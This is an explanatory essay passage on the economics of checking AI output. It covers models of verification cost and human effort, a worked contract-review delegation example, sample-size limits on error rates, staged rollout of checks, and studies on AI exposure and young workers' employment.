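The most informative comparison is within one project, and it suggests that a gap remains. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into an enjoyable website. The model did work that Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and neither he nor other AI models found major errors in it. But the first version, though accurate, was joyless, and the second was a children's game in which the reader had to ring bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't identify any of them itself.

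Epoch AI's results follow the same pattern. Fable 5.1 could make a chart but not judge how much to put in it, and GPT-6 Astra could run an experiment but not recognize its own setup error. These are only a few cases, and Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model is weak or the request was vague. The failed attempt to copy footnotes doesn't fit the pattern, although newer models may no longer fail at it.

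There is less support for the claim that the gap is growing. Surge AI measured a rise between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 from 22.0% to 48.3% in healthcare and from 23.8% to 42.5% in finance. In both tests, agents have to work out for themselves what needs doing. On the more tightly specified Corecraft tasks, the score rose only from 68.7% to 74.4%. Corecraft had less room to improve, but the odds of success also rose by only a third there, while they more than doubled in the other two tests. These are three tests from one company, and labs may have trained on similar tasks.

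Open-ended work is often harder for people too, and none of these studies fully accounts for that. To do so, researchers would need the same graders to score people and models on both kinds of work. A firm could arrange this by mixing its lawyers' contract reviews with the model's and having other lawyers grade them all blind. Suppose the lawyers get 96% of the closed items right (such as dates and liability caps) and 80% of the open ones (such as missing protections), while the model gets 94% and 62%. The model's score drops 32 points from closed to open items and the lawyers' drops 16, so only about half of the model's drop is a weakness the lawyers don't share.

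## The cost of checking and what it means for knowledge work

A blind comparison of contract reviews takes hours of the lawyers' time. Once the model is in use, checking its reviews takes more of their time, as long as no program can do it. Some economists now treat this checking as a separate cost, which may determine what work firms hand over to AI.

### Two costs that fall at different speeds

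Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the cost of having an AI system do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the cost of having a person find out whether the result is good. In the model it equals

w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the truth comes out, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

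A firm has reason to automate a task if the cost to automate is below the wage. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below its budget for checking. The two conditions divide tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (sorting tickets) | Runaway risk zone (contract advice whose faults appear in a dispute years later) |
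| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (copying an article into another company's website) | Pure tacit zone (keeping a supplier's goodwill) |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the first zone. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to check, and 35 are both. The gap is then 10 points, but 25 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues point out that the number of such tasks, rather than the gap, drives the risk.

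They expect the gap to widen, because firms can keep adding computing power but not experts' time. Experts may even become scarcer. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or by deliberate practice. If they learn only from routine work and AI does half of it, their experience eventually falls by half, and the cost to verify doubles if wages stay the same.

The widening gap follows from the model's assumptions and isn't a measurement. Several changes could make those assumptions wrong. Better records and simulations could show sooner whether work was correct. Simulated cases could give junior staff the experience they no longer get from routine work. Laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause would lead them to spend more on checking.

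Most importantly, AI could check AI's work, and the cost of checking would then also fall with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues reply that a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will accept its mistakes, so more work will appear verified while its real quality falls. Their model treats this as a large penalty, but they don't estimate its size. The weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made the same kinds of mistakes, which is some evidence for shared blind spots. But the strong judges made far fewer mistakes, and a checker can be useful without being fully independent.

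The model also counts checking as human verification only while nobody can turn it into a metric. Once a program can do the check, it counts as execution. The claim that human verification will remain the bottleneck is therefore partly true by definition, and how much work will still need human verification remains an open question.

### Why twice the work may take twice the effort

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, tries to explain why people who work with agents still seem to spend time in proportion to the size of the task. The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. Human effort H consists of saying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting it, and splitting the task into pieces that an agent can handle:

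H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions that the agent can't predict from the information it already has, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and splitting. In one simulation, 30% of the decisions are new to the agent. People spend 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more capable one. In both cases, doubling the size of the task doubles the total effort.

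A perfect automatic check would leave people with less to check and correct, but someone would still have to say what they want for each new decision, because knowing that an output is wrong doesn't tell anyone what the right one would be.

Liang admits that the result is "essentially bookkeeping", since it follows directly from five assumptions:

| Assumption | What would break it | Effect on human effort |
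|---|---|---|
| Each decision needs its own instructions | One rule settles many decisions, for example that every contract must cap liability | Much lower, and may grow more slowly than the task |
| A decision is either new or routine, and a fixed share is new | The agent can partly predict many decisions | Lower, but still proportional |
| Someone has to inspect part of the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs | Checking no longer grows with the task |
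| People know what they want | They find out only by reacting to drafts | At least proportional |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | It learns from each correction | Doubling the task adds only a fixed amount |

Liang expects the last assumption to fail before the others. The first assumption looks just as weak for a firm that repeats the same kind of work, because one page of rules can cover thousands of support tickets. The model fits a large new project better than a type of contract review the firm has done many times.

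### When to delegate

Both models lead to a simple rule. A firm should delegate a task if

cost of the output + cost of checking + expected loss from missed errors < cost of human work

The expected loss is the share of outputs with an error that the check misses, multiplied by the average loss from such an error. The cost of checking includes correcting the errors it finds. Correction can be a large part of that cost when, as in Epoch AI's test, even the best models meet only 65% of an employer's criteria. The cost of human work should include the losses from people's mistakes, or the comparison will be biased against AI.

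The figures in this example are invented. A lawyer costs $150 an hour and needs two hours to review a contract. Missing a serious problem costs the firm $20,000 on average. The lawyer misses a serious problem in 1% of contracts and the AI does in 6%, but a lawyer who checks the AI's review can catch some of its errors.

| Method | AI cost | Lawyer's time | Serious errors missed | Expected loss | Total |
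|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | – | $300 | 1% | $200 | $500 |
| AI, no check | $5 | – | 6% | $1,200 | $1,205 |
| AI, 20-minute check | $5 | $50 | 3% | $600 | $655 |
| AI, one-hour check | $5 | $150 | 1% | $200 | $355 |
| AI, two-hour check | $5 | $300 | 0.5% | $100 | $405 |

Here the firm should delegate the review to the AI and spend an hour checking the result. With a shorter check, using AI costs more overall than not using it. The price of the AI hardly matters, since making it free would save only $5.

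The result depends heavily on the $20,000 loss from a missed problem. If the loss were $2,000, the 20-minute check would be cheapest at $115, and even unchecked AI would cost $125, compared with $320 for the lawyer alone. The firm would face the same costs if the loss were still $20,000 but its customers bore nine-tenths of it. It would then choose the 20-minute check, although the one-hour check would cost the firm and its customers less in total. Catalini and colleagues fear this outcome across the economy, so they want firms to be liable for what their AI agents do.

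The rule also leaves out the setup cost. If the firm spends $60,000 to have lawyers write criteria and grade examples, and saves $145 per contract, it needs about 414 contracts to break even.

### What a sample can show

The one-hour check catches five of every six serious errors, so it is worth $150 as long as the AI makes such an error in more than 0.9% of contracts (0.009 × 5/6 × $20,000 = $150). If a better model's error rate is lower than that, the firm should stop checking every contract. It can estimate the error rate by having lawyers thoroughly check a random sample.

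If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A firm that finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks:

| Checks without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
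|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the lawyers find one error in 300 checks, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much work the AI does. At two hours each, 300 checks cost $90,000, which is $30 per contract for a firm with 3,000 contracts and 30 cents for one with 300,000. This is an exception to Liang's third assumption, because measuring quality takes no more effort as the volume grows.

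But checking a sample only measures the error rate and leaves most of the errors in place. With an error rate of 1%, a firm with 300,000 outputs still has about 3,000 bad ones. That may be fine for support tickets, where a mistake makes a customer wait a little longer. For the contracts in the example, the same rate would mean an expected loss of $200 per contract.

The limit also holds only if the lawyers recognize the errors they see. If they miss a third of them, 300 checks that find no errors put the error rate below 1.5% instead of 1%. The sample also doesn't cover later changes in the work, so the firm needs a new one when it switches models or starts to receive a new kind of contract.

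When a firm wants someone to look at every output, volume matters again. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, calculates the share of output that gets checked as

m + (1 − m) × h

where m is the share that a program can check and h is the fraction of the rest that people have time for. If a program can check 20% and people have time for half of the rest, the total is 60%. If the volume doubles and the staff doesn't, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. If a program can check everything, the volume makes no difference.

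An overloaded checker may also do each check less well. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has kept up with its submissions since 2021, with about four reviews per paper. But Gan found that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers are less confident in them.

### A check that loosens by stages

A firm can start by checking everything and move to samples as the evidence builds up. Suppose that it introduces an AI contract reviewer in three stages (the numbers are again invented):

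1. A lawyer approves every review of the first 100 contracts before anyone acts on it.
2. Up to the 500th contract, a lawyer checks the reviews afterwards.
3. From then on, a lawyer checks a weekly sample.

The first stage can stop a bad review, and the second can correct one after the firm has relied on it. The third mainly shows whether the error rate is still acceptable. If the lawyers find no errors in the first 100 reviews, the error rate is probably below 3%, and if they still find none after 500, it is probably below 0.6%. This is good evidence about common mistakes but not about rare ones. A problem that affects one contract in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

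The firm can limit the damage from rare mistakes by starting with short, standard, low-value contracts. In the delegation rule, this lowers the loss from each missed error. Renewals would also be a good place to start, because the lawyers can compare each one with the earlier version. The firm should be ready to go back a stage if a sample turns up a serious error or the AI company changes the model.

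### What happens to the value of expertise

As AI does more of the production, checking may make up more of the remaining work. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), researchers had a language model redesign public-sector roles by replacing tasks that AI could do. Nearly two thirds of the replacement tasks were to review, validate or check AI output. The researchers warn that some of these changes may provide only nominal human oversight.

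Whether such a change raises or lowers pay depends on which tasks are left. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two office jobs that computers transformed over about four decades. Software took over the simple tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with the difficult ones. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose 39% while employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the difficult tasks, such as tracking and pricing, and left mainly counting and stocking. More people could do this work, so employment rose 175% while wages fell 13%.

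The pattern in these two cases also appears in the paper's data on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction.

The same task can be simple for one worker and difficult for another. If AI finds the renewal date in a contract, a senior lawyer gains time for harder questions, but that chore may be a large part of what a new paralegal has to offer. Autor and Thompson expect a similar split in software, with AI raising senior engineers' pay, lowering juniors' pay and perhaps bringing more people into the field.

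A program can check both a complicated tax calculation, which takes expertise, and a typed address, which doesn't. So verifier's law may predict which tasks AI will learn first, but not whether the people who did them will earn more or less.

Autor and Thompson worry less than Catalini and colleagues about where future experts will come from. If entry-level jobs disappear, they expect other kinds of training to replace them, like residencies for doctors and simulators for pilots. Current data can't settle the question. In an illustrative calculation by Gan, a fall in entry-level hiring doesn't affect the number of senior checkers until the missing recruits would have become senior. Half of the eventual decline then takes about another 21 years.

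### Do checkable jobs go first?

If AI learns checkable tasks first, jobs that consist of such tasks should shrink first. Most employment studies measure exposure rather than checkability. Exposure usually means whether a language model could do a task or speed it up. Writing a strategy memo counts as exposed because a model can greatly speed it up, even though nobody can check the result automatically.

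In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) come closer to measuring checkability. They had a language model score 17,951 work tasks on how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. The score averages eight properties, including how easily someone can verify the result and how easily a computer can simulate the work. Tasks that require a body get a zero. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest.

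Across all occupations, this index has a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of exposure, but much of the agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. For tasks that people can do digitally, the correlation falls to 0.38, and with an exposure measure based on human ratings it is slightly negative. The index differs most from exposure for knowledge and creative work. A high score on the index doesn't mean that AI can already do the job. Tax preparers rank seventh, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 9% of Surge AI's tax assignments.

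The best-known evidence on employment compares occupations by their exposure to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed US payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). It fell because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

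Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the checkable tasks that used to justify entry-level jobs. In support of this, the decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and it doesn't appear where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work. But people may hand over a task because they can easily check the result or because they don't mind a few mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence about checkability.

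Critics have proposed other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Others have pointed to remote work, which is common in the same occupations. The August 2026 revision of the study tests these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 3.6 |
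| Interest rates | 17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. The adjustment for education may be correct, or it may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI may be replacing what graduates learn in college. The researchers present their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the decline. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK. However, Gan cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the effect of AI exposure on hiring often disappeared after they accounted for remote work.

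Gan's own results are also a reason for caution. Gan separates tasks that produce something from tasks that judge it, on the theory that AI will take over production first. White-collar occupations with a lot of production grew more slowly after 2022 than those with less, but they had done so in every period since 2012, and the gap didn't clearly change when generative AI arrived. Gan also found no effect on young people, but that test covered only people in the labor force and couldn't detect a fall in hiring within an occupation, the kind of decline Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

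Two details of the payroll data fit the theories poorly. First, Autor and Thompson predict lower pay and perhaps more jobs for junior engineers, but young workers in exposed occupations have so far lost jobs while their base pay has held up. This could still change, since employers can stop hiring faster than they can cut wages. Second, the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink is highest for mid-level workers (42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level workers), but their employment shows no comparable decline. However, the index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it can't show whether juniors do the more checkable part of the work.

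A better test would compare occupations with similar exposure but different scores on the index. Proofreaders and editors both work with text that language models handle well, but a proofreader's corrections are much easier to check than an editor's judgment. If jobs that are easier to check are automated first, employment should fall among proofreaders before it falls among editors.
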